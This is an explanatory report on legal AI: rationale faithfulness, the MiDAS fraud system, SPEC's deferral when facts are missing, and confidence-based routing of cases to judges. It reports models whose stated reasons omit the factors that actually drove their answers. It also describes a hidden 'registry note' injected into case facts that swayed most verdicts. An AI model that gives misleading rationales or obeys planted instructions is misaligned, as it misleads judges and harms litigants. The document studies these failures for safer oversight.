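For each case, the main measure took as many of the model's highest-ranked paragraphs as the lawyer had marked and calculated the share that he had marked too. The average was 53.6%, compared with 35.1% for random selection. Measured against the Court's references instead, the average was 45.1%, compared with 30.2% for random selection. Training the model directly on the Court's references did not improve its agreement with the lawyer, which was then 51.4%.

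On the same 50 cases, the model named the articles nearly as well as the lawyer, scoring 87.6 to the lawyer's 92.3 on a measure that penalizes both missed and wrongly added articles. So the model often gave the right answer while pointing to paragraphs that a lawyer would not rely on. For example, it treated mentions of medical examinations as signs of torture even without concrete evidence. A judge who checked only its answers would have had little reason to suspect this.

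The selected paragraphs may not fully explain a prediction, even though the model predicts from them alone, because the researchers concede that information probably leaks from the discarded ones. The model reads all the paragraphs together before it selects any, so its internal representation of a selected paragraph can include content from a discarded one. The comparison with one lawyer is also limited because it doesn't show how often two lawyers would choose the same paragraphs.

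*Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) involved more legal experts. Its model predicts whether the Court found a violation, and two extraction methods then identify the passages behind each prediction. A method scores well on faithfulness if the model's confidence stays high when it is given only those passages and drops when they are removed.

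For ten cases, one expert marked the facts that supported the outcome. A second expert then assessed whether the passages chosen by the first expert and by each method supported a violation and were enough to establish it. The methods had strong faithfulness scores, but the model's reasons differed substantially from the experts'. The sample was small, and the first expert knew that the Court had found a violation, so she was looking for facts that supported that finding. Still, the result fits the earlier one. An accurate account of what influenced a model's prediction can be a poor legal argument, and a judge needs to know that before she adopts the passages as her own reasons.

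Namazov and colleagues also found a possible source of bad reasons in the training data. An earlier dataset of Strasbourg cases had 3,549 training examples labelled "no violation", but the Court had reached that finding in only 652. Most of the others were cases the Court had declined to examine, in whole or in part. A model trained on those labels could learn the signs of an inadmissible application and present them as reasons for finding no violation.

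### Whether the stated reasons produced the answer

Written reasons are harder to check than marked passages, because a language model can write a good legal argument for an answer it reached another way. Researchers test for this by changing part of the input and seeing whether the answer changes.

Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, changed the legal question while keeping the facts the same. In one test, they asked models whether a state had violated Article 8 of the Convention, on private life, and then asked about Article 3, on torture. The models almost always named the article they were asked about, but the verdict changed in only 31% to 59% of cases, depending on the model. Rewording the question without changing the article altered 14% to 23% of verdicts, so some of the changes seen when the article was switched were probably noise.

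An unchanged verdict is not always a fault, since a state may have violated neither article. Another test, which replaced the name of a cited precedent with "Doe v. Roe" but left the surrounding text alone, is weaker still. At most 21.7% of answers changed, but a careful lawyer would also have kept her answer if the text still showed what the precedent had decided. The study used about 30 cases per test and models with at most 70 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. It still establishes that a model can name the right law without its verdict depending on that law.

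Sadhu and colleagues also added a false "registry note" to the facts. The note told the model to find a violation, and between 73% and 96% of the verdicts then matched that instruction, although some would have matched without it. A party could hide a similar note in an exhibit, and a judge reading the rationale would learn of the note's influence only if the rationale mentioned it.

*Lie to Me* (2026) measures that kind of disclosure in twelve reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. The researchers add a hint to each question and identify the answers that shift towards it. The faithfulness rate is the share of those answers whose written reasoning acknowledges the hint. If a hint changed 40 answers and the reasoning acknowledged it in 10, the rate would be 25%.

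A related test measures whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. In the version used in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a predictor sees a question and the model's answer, then guesses how the model will answer a changed question, once with the explanation and once without. If the explanation improves the guesses, it contains information about how the model behaves.

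*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that models' explanations do help in this way, but it also reports a failure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a person earned more than $50,000 and gave occupation as the main reason. When the researchers changed the person's race and marital status, which the explanation hadn't mentioned, the prediction reversed. If a risk assessment had a similar omission, a judge would see an unobjectionable reason and not the other factors that affected the result.

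Probably the most useful test for a court is to change a fact that should decide the case and see whether the prediction changes as it should. *JPO* (2026) applied this test to software that predicts criminal judgments. Legal experts edited one such fact, such as the quantity of drugs or the severity of an injury, in each of 500 cases, and the researchers counted how often the prediction changed as it should. They had trained the predicting model on explanations written by a second model that knew the real verdict. In early trials, the second model reasoned backwards from the verdict. When the researchers required it to reason forwards from the facts, the predicting model responded to the edited facts much more often.

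A court could do the same with Penney's file. If it changed the date of her text message from 25 January to 10 February, she would have given notice 19 days after seeing the crack, and the claim should fail under the 14-day clause. If the software still proposed an award, its answer would not have come from steps 1 to 5. Court staff could run such tests on closed cases before the software goes into use and after each update. Good results would make the software's rationales more credible in general, but the judge would still have to open the photograph at step 6.

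## Detecting missing facts before a decision

The photograph in Ruth Penney's file shows a crack in her worktop but not its cause. The court's software could still propose an award in her favour with a stated confidence of 80%. That figure is an estimate of how likely the award is to be right, given the file. The judge can't tell from it whether the file contains the facts needed to decide the claim.

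Suppose nine in ten customers with cracked worktops win. A model that gave each of them a 90% chance would be well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matched its accuracy, but it would have no evidence about Penney's worktop. More reasoning about the same file would not supply that evidence, so somebody would have to question the fitter or inspect the stone.

*Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) uses "presumptuousness" for confident answers given when information may be lacking. Engineers usually treat deferral, or declining to answer, as a trade-off in which the model answers fewer questions but gets a larger share of them right. Afane and colleagues argue that deferral in adjudication is instead a procedural requirement, because the proper response to insufficient evidence is more fact-finding.

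In American unemployment insurance, state agencies pay benefits to people who lost their jobs through no fault of their own, and an adjudicator decides who qualifies. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) explicitly requires the agency to take the initiative in obtaining sufficient facts before it decides. The agency needs facts such as "he destroyed a machine" rather than conclusions such as "we dismissed him for misconduct." But the investigation should not be so exhaustive that it unduly delays payment.

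A civil court usually relies on the parties for evidence. Penney's judge can ask for an expert's report, but if nobody can establish the cause of the crack, she must still decide the claim by the burden of proof. Software that detects missing facts is therefore most useful to her before or during the hearing, while the parties can still supply them.

### Fraud findings without evidence in Michigan

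Michigan's unemployment agency used software that treated missing information as proof of fraud. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, in its *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, described how the system, called MiDAS, worked from October 2013. It contained no language model, only fixed if-then rules. State law defined fraud as an overpayment caused by an intentional and material misrepresentation or omission, so the agency had to establish what the claimant intended. MiDAS handled a typical case in four steps:

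1. It compared benefit payments with the wages that employers reported for each quarter. If an employer gave no weekly figures, it divided the quarter's wages equally among the 13 weeks.
2. If wages and benefits then overlapped, it flagged the case and sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants who had chosen paperless contact got a generic email asking them to check their online account, even if their benefits had ended long before.
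3. If the claimant did not reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post, it recorded an intentional misrepresentation. It did the same if she ticked "I needed the money", even if she also denied giving false information.
4. It demanded repayment and a penalty of up to four times the overpayment. If she didn't pay, it started the seizure of her tax refunds, and the agency could then take part of her wages.

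The first step alone could create a false suspicion. A worker might earn $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, lose her job and draw benefits for the other eight. Her wages would average $500 a week over the 13 weeks, so she would appear to have worked while claiming benefits.

Patti Jo Cahoo, who sued over the system, received a demand to repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty because she had not returned the questionnaire. She claimed she had not known about it, although someone had opened her online account 22 times before the decision. Even if she had read the questionnaire and ignored it, her silence would not have shown that she had lied to get benefits.

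The agency switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015. That October, the U.S. Department of Labor reminded states in *Federal Requirements to Protect Individual Rights in State Unemployment Compensation Overpayment Prevention* (2015) that they must investigate fully before any determination and contact the claimant again when accounts conflict. It also told them that agency staff, not an automated system, must make findings of fraud, because those findings depend on credibility and intent.

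The best count of the errors comes from the agency's own final review, reported in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The review covered 62,784 cases in which the claimant had not appealed. Reviewers reversed the findings in 85% of the 40,195 cases the computer had resolved and 44% of the 22,589 cases an investigator had handled after the computer started them, about 44,000 in total. A widely quoted error rate of 93% comes from an earlier, partial review, which found no fraud in 20,965 of 22,427 cases, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017).

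In most of the reversed findings, the agency concluded that the claimants had been overpaid but had not intended fraud. MiDAS had often detected a real overpayment but wrongly classified it as fraud, with no means of investigating the claimant's intent.

The two reversal rates show that bringing in a person was not enough to prevent reversals. They do not measure the benefit of having an investigator, since the cases that went to investigators may have been different from the start. According to the district court, staff could base their own fraud decisions on the same if-then rules. A reviewer who follows those rules without contacting the claimant also lacks evidence of intent.

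In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court recounts that Grant Bauserman received a bill for $19,910 and protested on time. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency seized his tax refund before considering the evidence he had submitted. After reading it, the agency declared its finding void and returned the money. The court allowed him and others to sue the state for damages. The Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) records the final approval of a $20 million settlement.

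### How SPEC looks for gaps

Afane and colleagues at Stanford University built SPEC (Structured Prompting for Evidence Checklists), a system that must list the missing facts before it may decide. The Colorado Department of Labor and Employment gave them access to its internal guide, which lists the facts adjudicators must establish for each ground of eligibility.

For a claim *q*, let F be the facts stated in it and R the legal requirements that apply. The information gap G is then:

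G = {r ∈ R : r is not satisfied by facts F in q}

The system should decide only if G, the set of gaps, is empty. Read literally, the formula also counts a requirement that the facts contradict as a gap, so the system could never find anyone ineligible. SPEC's actual instructions define a gap as a requirement that the facts leave wholly or partly unaddressed, and only a critical gap blocks a decision. A gap is critical if a statute or precedent requires the missing fact or if that fact could change the outcome.

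One of the paper's cases concerns a worker who quit on 15 May, within a week of a cut in her hourly pay from $35 to $25. Her employer called the cut permanent and cited budget constraints. The usual local rate for the job is $32 to $38. To qualify, she must meet two requirements: the reduction was unreasonable, and she objected to it and did not accept the new terms. SPEC processes such a case in five stages:

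1. **Retrieval.** The software finds the relevant statutes, precedents and parts of the guide, and copies them as complete passages. It may not draw any conclusions.
2. **Requirements checklist.** A language model turns the passages into a list of required elements, considerations and principles from case law. It does not yet assess the claim.
3. **Fact verification.** Another call to the model compares each item with the facts. It marks an item satisfied, quoting the supporting words, or unaddressed, and labels each unaddressed item critical or irrelevant.
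4. **Supervisory review.** A further call checks those labels. It can reject an item marked satisfied if the support is legally insufficient, and it can fill a gap if the stated facts reasonably imply the answer.
5. **Result.** If no critical gap remains, the software proposes a decision with its legal basis. Otherwise it answers "inconclusive" and lists the facts that an adjudicator should obtain.

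In this comparison, the software accepts a stated fact unless another contradicts it. It must not conclude from silence that something did not happen, or assume that missing information favours either side. MiDAS, by contrast, counted an unanswered questionnaire against the claimant. If the worker and the employer disagree on a fact that decides the case, the software marks a critical gap instead of choosing between them.

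The paper gives the requirements for the pay-cut case but not SPEC's answer. Applying SPEC's rules by hand produces something like this:

| Checklist item | What the claim contains | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the cut | $10 an hour, or 29%, to $7 below the lowest usual local rate | Addressed; supports "unreasonable" |
| Whether it affected one worker or everyone in the same class | Nothing | Critical gap |
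| Employer's finances and economic conditions | "Budget constraints" | Incomplete; a conclusion without figures |
| Whether similar workers accepted the cut | Nothing | Gap, unless she was the only one affected |
| Loss of overtime or shift pay | The cut was to the basic hourly rate | Irrelevant |
| She objected and did not accept the new terms | She quit within a week | Objection unaddressed; critical gap |

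The last row requires the most judgment. Quitting within a week suggests that she did not accept the lower rate, and a supervisory model might infer an objection from it. But she may have said nothing to her employer before leaving, and the requirement mentions an objection separately. The safer result is "inconclusive", with a question to the worker about what she told her employer and when. An adjudicator could sensibly ask this before requesting the company's accounts, because if the worker had accepted the new terms, she would fail that requirement and the accounts would no longer matter.

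### What the experiments found

To test SPEC, Afane and colleagues wrote 250 questions based on Colorado law. They left one to four critical facts out of 56% of the questions, so that the right answer was "inconclusive". The others contained everything needed for an answer. Every system received the same statutes, regulations and official guidance.

The researchers first gave four systems an ordinary prompt asking for a clear determination. They then gave three of them longer instructions, telling them to answer "inconclusive" and name the missing facts if critical information was absent. SPEC ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

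| System | Complete cases right | Incomplete cases right | All cases right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, ordinary prompt | 84% | 8% | 42% |
| NotebookLM, ordinary prompt | 90% | 8% | 44% |
| Gemini 3, ordinary prompt | 90% | 15% | 48% |
| GPT 5.2, ordinary prompt | 85% | 30% | 54% |
| Sonnet 4.5, told when to defer | 90% | 44% | 64% |
| Gemini 3, told when to defer | 88% | 65% | 75% |
| GPT 5.2, told when to defer | 68% | 90% | 80% |
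| SPEC | 89% | 89% | 89% |

With the ordinary prompt, the four systems answered an average of about 15% of incomplete cases correctly. A program that printed "inconclusive" every time would have scored 56% overall, higher than any of them. Sonnet 4.5 found the claimant ineligible in 94 of the 139 incomplete cases, although none of them contained a disqualifying fact. Files with a single missing fact were especially hard, and Sonnet 4.5 and NotebookLM each got 7% of them right. Those are also the files a busy adjudicator could most easily mistake for complete ones.

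The instructions to defer raised GPT 5.2's score on incomplete cases from 30% to 90% but cut its score on complete cases from 85% to 68%. Afane and colleagues call this the determination–deferral tradeoff. Sonnet 4.5 did not show this tradeoff. It improved on both types of case but still decided more than half of the incomplete ones. SPEC, also running on Sonnet 4.5, deferred correctly in 89% of incomplete cases and kept almost all of the accuracy on complete ones. Since the model was the same, the difference must come from the procedure.

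More elaborate reasoning methods made GPT 5.2 worse at deferring when facts were missing. With the longer instructions alone, it got 90% of incomplete cases right. Afane and colleagues combined the same instructions with each of five established methods, including chain-of-thought, in which the model writes out intermediate steps, and a debate between several copies of the model. Scores on incomplete cases were then only 49% to 64%, although the researchers describe the methods' gains as marginal. When they also added an explicit instruction to identify gaps, scores on incomplete cases rose to between 84% and 96%, but scores on complete cases fell to between 50% and 74%.

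Afane and colleagues merged some of SPEC's stages to find out which parts matter. When one call to the model did both the fact verification and the supervisory review, accuracy on incomplete cases fell from 89% to 70%. Merging the checklist with the verification instead gave 73%, and doing all three jobs in one call gave 75%. They conclude that the separate supervisor contributes most, but the gap between 70% and 75% is about seven cases out of 139, which is too few to rank the parts. There is stronger evidence that keeping all three separate helps.

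The even balance between the two scores also depends on the underlying model. With Gemini 3, SPEC decided more readily and missed more gaps, while with GPT 5.2 it deferred more often, including on complete cases. An agency that changed its model would have to repeat the test.

### From test questions to real claims

Real claims may be incomplete far more often than the test questions are. Afane and colleagues cite a finding that adjudicators sought more facts in 87% of claims and suggest that SPEC's advantage would be even larger in practice. The table below applies the measured accuracy rates to 1,000 claims, 870 of them incomplete.

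| System | Incomplete claims decided too early | Complete claims decided wrongly or deferred | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2, ordinary prompt | 609 | 20 | 629 |
| GPT 5.2, told when to defer | 87 | 42 | 129 |
| SPEC | 96 | 14 | 110 |
| Always "inconclusive" | 0 | 130 | 130 |

SPEC's advantage over the ordinary prompt grows from 35 percentage points to 52, but its advantage over GPT 5.2 with instructions to defer shrinks from 9 points to about 2. At this mix, a program that deferred every case would be right 87% of the time, so overall accuracy is a poor way to choose a system. An agency would do better to count premature decisions and needless deferrals separately. A premature denial can leave an unemployed person without income, and a premature approval can lead to a demand for repayment. A needless deferral prolongs a fact-finding process that can already take weeks.

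The 87% is a loose estimate of how many claims lack a critical fact, because an adjudicator may ask for more information out of caution. The gaps in the experiment were also simpler than real ones, because the researchers removed facts from complete stories, while real files contain vague statements, conflicting accounts and facts whose relevance the parties dispute. SPEC's rule of accepting uncontradicted statements suits a written test question better than a claim from someone with a reason to distort the facts.

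All the questions came from one state's law, and the paper mentions none held back to test the finished design. The researchers have released the questions and their evaluation code, but Colorado's guide is not public, so outsiders cannot fully reproduce the results. Newer models have since replaced the ones in the study and may defer better. However, Afane and colleagues cite an earlier test of unanswerable questions in which larger models did no better than smaller ones, and extra training in reasoning made performance worse.

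SPEC also depends on the checklist being complete. If the first model leaves out the requirement that the worker objected, the later stages won't check for it, and the file can look ready for a decision. The supervisory call reviews the list but may miss the same item. A person could also check the list, which is a good place for a review point because it is much shorter than the file. A court would first need someone to write guides like Colorado's for the claims it hears. For Penney's claim, even a short guide with an entry for the cause of the defect would have shown that step 6 had no evidence to support it.

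Nobody in the study used SPEC to decide a claim. Afane and colleagues expect an explicit list of gaps to help adjudicators more than a confident answer they must second-guess, but they did not test this. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest evidence, from a test of a different tool in the same Colorado department. One language model read the worker's and employer's statements and suggested topics to follow up, such as an accusation of sleeping on a night shift. The adjudicator chose among the topics, a second model drafted questions, and the adjudicator edited them.

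In a randomised trial on real past claims, adjudicators rated this tool highly, and the fact-finding was substantially better than in the department's historical records. But adjudicators who worked without the tool in the same trial did just as well in quality and speed, so the improvement over past practice may have come from the trial conditions, such as more time or attention for each claim. The tool may have made work more consistent between adjudicators. A similar trial of SPEC could give some adjudicators its list of gaps and others only the file, then count how often each group decided too early or asked for unnecessary facts.

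## Confidence scores and the routing of cases to judges

The software may get the result wrong even when a file contains every fact the law requires. A court whose judges can't read every draft closely might use the software's confidence score to route cases, sending low-scoring drafts to a judge for full review and clearing the rest with a lighter check or none.

Routing helps only if the software makes fewer mistakes on the cases it clears than on the cases it sends to a judge. A court can test this on closed cases, but a confidence score can perform very well on one measure and still be useless for choosing which cases a judge should see.

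### Measuring calibration, coverage and risk

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator groups outputs with similar confidence into bins, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |aₘ − cₘ|

N is the number of outputs, and nₘ is the number in bin m. aₘ is the share of outputs in that bin that are right, and cₘ is their average stated confidence. Suppose the software gives 60 drafts a confidence of 90%, and 48 of them (80%) are right. It gives another 40 drafts a confidence of 60%, and 26 of them (65%) are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

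A model can reach an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero by giving every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out. Such a score doesn't distinguish one case from another. On a set of Strasbourg judgments in which the Court found a violation in 89.8% of cases, such a program would answer "violation, 89.8%" every time.

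Evaluators therefore also measure discrimination, usually with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen case with a violation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. The constant program would score 0.898 × 0.102, or about 0.092.

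Selective prediction, in which a model answers only the cases on which its confidence passes a threshold, needs two more measures. For case i, let gᵢ be 1 if the software clears the case and 0 if it sends it to a judge, and let eᵢ be 1 if its answer is wrong and 0 if it is right:

Coverage = Σ gᵢ / N

Selective risk = Σ gᵢeᵢ / Σ gᵢ

If the software clears 600 of 1,000 cases and gets 30 of those wrong, its coverage is 60% and its selective risk is 5%. The unreviewed errors make up 3% of all cases. A stricter threshold usually lowers the risk but leaves more work for the judges.

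### Where a confidence score comes from

A model that chooses between fixed labels gives each one a probability, and engineers can use the highest as its confidence score. This takes less computation than other ways of getting a score. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) cites evidence that the highest probability is consistently miscalibrated on reasoning and multiple-choice questions.

Repeated sampling runs the same case through the model several times with some random variation. In Monte Carlo dropout, engineers switch off a random part of the network on each run and compare the results. A case that gets 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7 on three runs has an average of 0.67, and the wide spread is also a sign of uncertainty. Santosh, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *The Craft of Selective Prediction*, found that dropout separated right answers from wrong ones on Strasbourg cases better than a single run's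 probabilities did, though it needed more computing.

A court could also ask several models and treat disagreement among them as a sign of doubt. The best legal measurement of this is Arbel and Hoffman's *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), which hid one clause in each of 119 commercial contracts and asked six models to choose, from four options, what the parties had agreed. The models were right 87% of the time on average. All six were right on 87 contracts, and all six were wrong on five. If their errors had been independent, all six would have been right on only about 53 contracts, and there would almost certainly have been none that all six got wrong.

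Agreement was still informative, since the answer was right on 87 of the 89 contracts where all six models agreed. But a panel that required a majority would have missed all five shared errors, because at least four models chose the same wrong option each time. The panel gave no answer on eight other contracts.

The shared errors all involved clauses that reversed a usual rule. One clause let a licensee pass its rights to anyone without the owner's consent. The models were right on 93.6% of ordinary clauses and 59.8% of unusual ones, although Arbel and Hoffman had a model classify the clauses and treat the split as suggestive. A judge should give less weight to the models' agreement when one party claims to have made an unusual bargain.

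The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) gave three consumer systems 60 disputes based on Indian contract cases and asked for a verdict and a confidence score from 1 to 10 on each. Meta AI gave a wrong verdict with a confidence of 9 or 10 in 19 of the 60 cases, Perplexity in nine and ChatGPT in four. The prompt told each system to answer definitively, as the equivalent of a Supreme Court judge, which may have raised its stated confidence.

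*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang, 2026) tested 15 leading models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that stated confidence tracked accuracy more closely in reasoning models than in ordinary chat models. The chat models rounded their confidence to a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of answers, so a court that raised its threshold from 91% to 94% might see almost no change in which cases go to judges. Training can help, as in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), where it led a model to state low confidence in most of its wrong answers.

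Two methods of measuring confidence can also give very different results for the same legal question. Arbel and Hoffman reanalysed a study by Jonathan Choi in which a model answered reworded versions of contested legal questions. For one question, the model's word probabilities implied that its verdict changed in at least 28% of the rewordings, while its stated confidence implied at most 3.5%. A court should therefore choose one method before it sets a threshold, and set a new threshold if it changes the method.

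### Conformal prediction with 19 cases per outcome

Conformal prediction turns a score into a set of possible answers, built to contain the right one at a chosen rate. It works with any model and does not make the model more accurate. For a court that must find "violation" or "no violation", it works like this:

1. The court chooses a target error rate, here 10%.
2. Engineers take closed cases that they did not use to train the model: 19 with a violation and 19 without. The model gives each case a probability *s* of a violation.
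3. They calculate how badly each probability fits the true outcome. This misfit is 1 − *s* for a case with a violation and *s* for a case without one.
4. They sort the 19 misfits for each outcome from smallest to largest. The threshold is the one at position (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18. (If this calculation gives a fraction, they round up.)
5. For a new case, they keep "violation" if 1 − *s* is no higher than the threshold from the violation cases. They keep "no violation" if *s* is no higher than the threshold from the other group.
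6. If one label remains, the software commits to it. If both remain, a judge reviews the case.

Suppose the 18th smallest misfit is 0.40 for the violation cases and 0.75 for the others.

| Probability of a violation | Misfit with "violation" (limit 0.40) | Misfit with "no violation" (limit 0.75) | Labels kept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | Violation | Commit |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Both | Review |
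| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 | No violation | Commit |

The 18th position comes from an argument about ranks. If a new violation case resembles the 19 old ones, its misfit is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all 20 are ranked together. It therefore has an 18 in 20 chance of being no higher than the 18th smallest old misfit, so the set keeps the right label 90% of the time. That rate is an average over possible samples. With only 19 cases, the true rate for a particular threshold can easily be six or seven percentage points higher or lower.

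The method can keep the right label in at least 90% of the cases with each outcome, and yet more than 10% of the results where the software commits to a single label can be wrong. If 898 of 1,000 cases involve a violation and the method drops the right label in 10% of those, the software commits to "no violation" in about 90 of them. If it also correctly commits to "no violation" in 46 of the 102 cases without a violation, then about 90 of its 136 "no violation" results, or about two-thirds, are wrong.

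*Conformal Calibration* (2025) adds that a set can meet its target and still be too large to be useful. A weak model would keep both labels in nearly every case and send those cases to the judge.

With a more accurate model, the set can also be empty. If the limits were 0.20 and 0.50, a case with a probability of 0.65 would fit neither outcome. When the set is empty, one recent system for Strasbourg cases adds the more probable label and so commits to one outcome. A court would do better to send such a case to a judge, because its score is unusual for both outcomes.

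### Tests on Strasbourg cases

Santosh and colleagues call their 2024 work the first systematic study of selective prediction for legal texts. They trained models on judgments from 2001 to 2016 and tested them on those from 2017 to 2019. Larger models were more accurate but tended to be overconfident on the harder tasks. Penalizing confident errors during training reduced overconfidence without lowering accuracy. These models are small by current standards, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

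It also identifies a weakness in all research on these judgments. The Court often finalises its statement of the facts after it knows the outcome, so the wording may contain hints about the outcome that a pending case would lack.

*Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026), an August preprint by an author at the company JudicialMind, reports a more recent test on 1,000 cases from the same collection. It examines whether software can predict outcomes better by scoring each paragraph of the facts and then combining the scores with several mathematical tools for handling uncertainty.

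Combining paragraph scores did not improve discrimination between cases with and without a violation. On a sample of 200 cases, half with a violation, the models' own estimates had AUROCs of 0.851 for GPT-5.5 and 0.830 for Claude Opus 4.8. When the tools combined each model's paragraph scores, the AUROCs were 0.783 and 0.816, respectively. A simple average of word-frequency scores, which used no language model, reached 0.837. With only 200 cases, these differences are too small to rank the systems.

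Combining the scores also raised the calibration error of Opus 4.8 from 0.158 to 0.457. One of the tools, Bayesian odds, shows how this can happen. Odds are the chance of a violation divided by the chance of none, so a base rate of 89.8% gives odds of about 8.8. The tool starts from those odds and, for each paragraph, multiplies them by the paragraph's own odds divided by 8.8. A paragraph with a score of 0.70 has odds of 2.33 and a ratio of about 0.27, so it cuts the odds of a violation by almost three-quarters, even though the model's score for it favoured the applicant.

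In one case, a man wanted to be recognised as a child's father, and the national courts had rejected his claim as too late. Opus 4.8 scored the nine paragraphs between 0.56 and 0.97, with an average of 0.79. The tool turned these scores into a 12% chance of a violation, although the Court had found one. Saka explains the damage as a pull towards the more common outcome, but in this example the tool moved the estimate towards the less common one. Simple averaging instead kept the error for Opus 4.8 at 0.160.

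The paper's main claim is about a router that is tuned to clear as many cases as possible while keeping errors among the cleared cases below a limit. The router was tested on all 1,000 cases, but the language models scored only 200 of them, so it must have used the word-frequency scores. The last column below, added for comparison, gives the share of errors that judges would see if the court chose the same number of cases for review at random.

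| Router and accuracy target | Cases cleared | Accuracy on cleared cases | Wrong and unreviewed, of all cases | Errors sent to review | Errors sent to review at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned, 95% | 29.1% | 85.9% | 3.8% | 72.1% | 70.9% |
| Tuned, 95% | 14.0% | 96.8% | 0.5% | 96.3% | 86.0% |
| Untuned, 90% | 52.0% | 85.4% | 7.7% | 51.9% | 48.0% |
| Tuned, 90% | 19.6% | 96.2% | 1.1% | 92.5% | 80.4% |

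At the 95% target, the tuned router was right on 96.8% of the cases it cleared without review, and in only 0.5% of all cases was it wrong with no judge reviewing the case. But it cleared only 14% of cases, so judges would still have to review the other 86%. The paper's abstract omits the 14% figure.

The high violation rate also makes the accuracy less impressive. A program that cleared 140 cases at random and called each one a violation would get about 14 wrong, while the router gets four or five wrong. That is a real improvement, but much smaller than the improvement over a coin toss. The untuned router was barely better than random selection.

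The guarantee failed for the rarer outcome. The error rate for "no violation" exceeded the limit in 46% of the random splits of the data, although the design allowed for this in only 5%. The 1,000 cases included just 102 without a violation, which is too few to set a reliable threshold. A wrong "no violation" is also the more serious mistake for an applicant whose rights the state has breached.

Saka also says that the combining tools, without the one that performed worst, made language models safer at routing. On the balanced sample, the share of errors sent to review rose from about 68% to 87%. But the tools cut the share of cases cleared from between 51% and 59% to about 21%. Dividing the unreviewed errors by the cases cleared gives an error rate of about 22% for Opus 4.8 with the tools and 14% without them. The tools caught more errors because they sent more cases to judges, and the cases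 they cleared were more likely to contain errors.

### Model doubt and disagreement between judges

A probability near 50% can mean that the model has learned too little to identify the answer, or that the law supports either of two answers. Better training might remove the first kind of doubt, but the second requires a judge, or several, to choose an answer and give reasons.

*Through the Lens of Split Vote* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2024) examines how Strasbourg judges voted on 17,604 alleged violations, counting each Convention article in a case separately. Only about 7% of the votes were split, and in about 60% of the split votes by seven-judge chambers, a single judge dissented. Judges disagreed more when the case was against a state with a high democracy rating or involved a vulnerable applicant.

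The model did worse on split votes than on unanimous ones and was less well calibrated. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrongly added violations, was 69.3 for unanimous votes and 53.7 for split ones. Among split votes, the model's measured difficulty with a case had almost no relation to how evenly the judges divided (a correlation of −0.068), so a court couldn't use it to tell a six-to-one case from a four-to-three case.

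Xu and colleagues distinguish ordinary calibration, or "confidence calibration", from human calibration, in which the model's probabilities match the division among judges. For a yes-or-no question, they measure human calibration as the gap between the model's probability of a violation and the share of judges who voted for one. If four of seven judges (57%) find a violation and the model's probability is 95%, the gap is 38 percentage points.

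Temperature scaling is a standard correction that makes a model's probabilities less extreme without changing its answers. On unanimous votes, it reduced the calibration error from 0.233 to 0.030, but the average gap from the judges' votes rose from 25 to 37 points. Both changes make sense because a model that gets 70% of unanimous cases right should state 70%, even though the judges had no doubt.

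The study used a small model that predates today's language models, and judges who voted the same way may have had private doubts. But the results still show why a judge shouldn't read a confidence score as a measure of how open a legal question is. The judges of that court might all agree that Ruth Penney's text message counts as written notice even if the software's confidence is only 55%, and they might disagree about a question where its confidence is 95%.

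### Deciding when to defer

A fixed threshold ignores the possibility that the judge is wrong too. Learning to defer is a family of methods that compare the two. The software should pass a case *x* to the judge when:

expected loss from the model's answer to *x* > expected loss from the judge's answer to *x* + cost of review

The expected loss is the chance of a mistake multiplied by the harm it does. Suppose a wrong decision in Penney's claim does $1,500 of harm and a review costs $100. At 80% confidence, the model's expected loss is 0.20 × $1,500 = $300. If the judge is wrong in 10% of such cases, her expected loss is $150. Adding the cost of the review brings the total to $250, so the software should defer to her. If she is wrong in 15% of them, the total is $325, so the software should keep the case.

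Saka uses a simpler rule that ignores the judge's mistakes. It clears a case if the chance of an error is no more than the cost of review divided by the cost of an error. Here that ratio is $100 / $1,500, or 6.7%, so the software would need a confidence of at least 93.3% to clear a case.

The fuller rule depends on the judges' error rate, which courts rarely know. Most judgments can't be checked against a known correct answer, and only some losing parties appeal. A court could ask two judges to decide the same closed files separately. If they disagree on 20% of yes-or-no questions, one of them must be wrong each time they disagree, so their average error rate is at least 10%. But this method misses any mistake that both judges make, and if the law allows either answer, a disagreement isn't an error.

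The court would also need the judges' error rate for the particular kind of case. Judges probably make more mistakes in the difficult cases that software sends them than in their work as a whole, so their average error rate would make deferring to them look safer than it is. Their error rate can also change once they see the software's answer.

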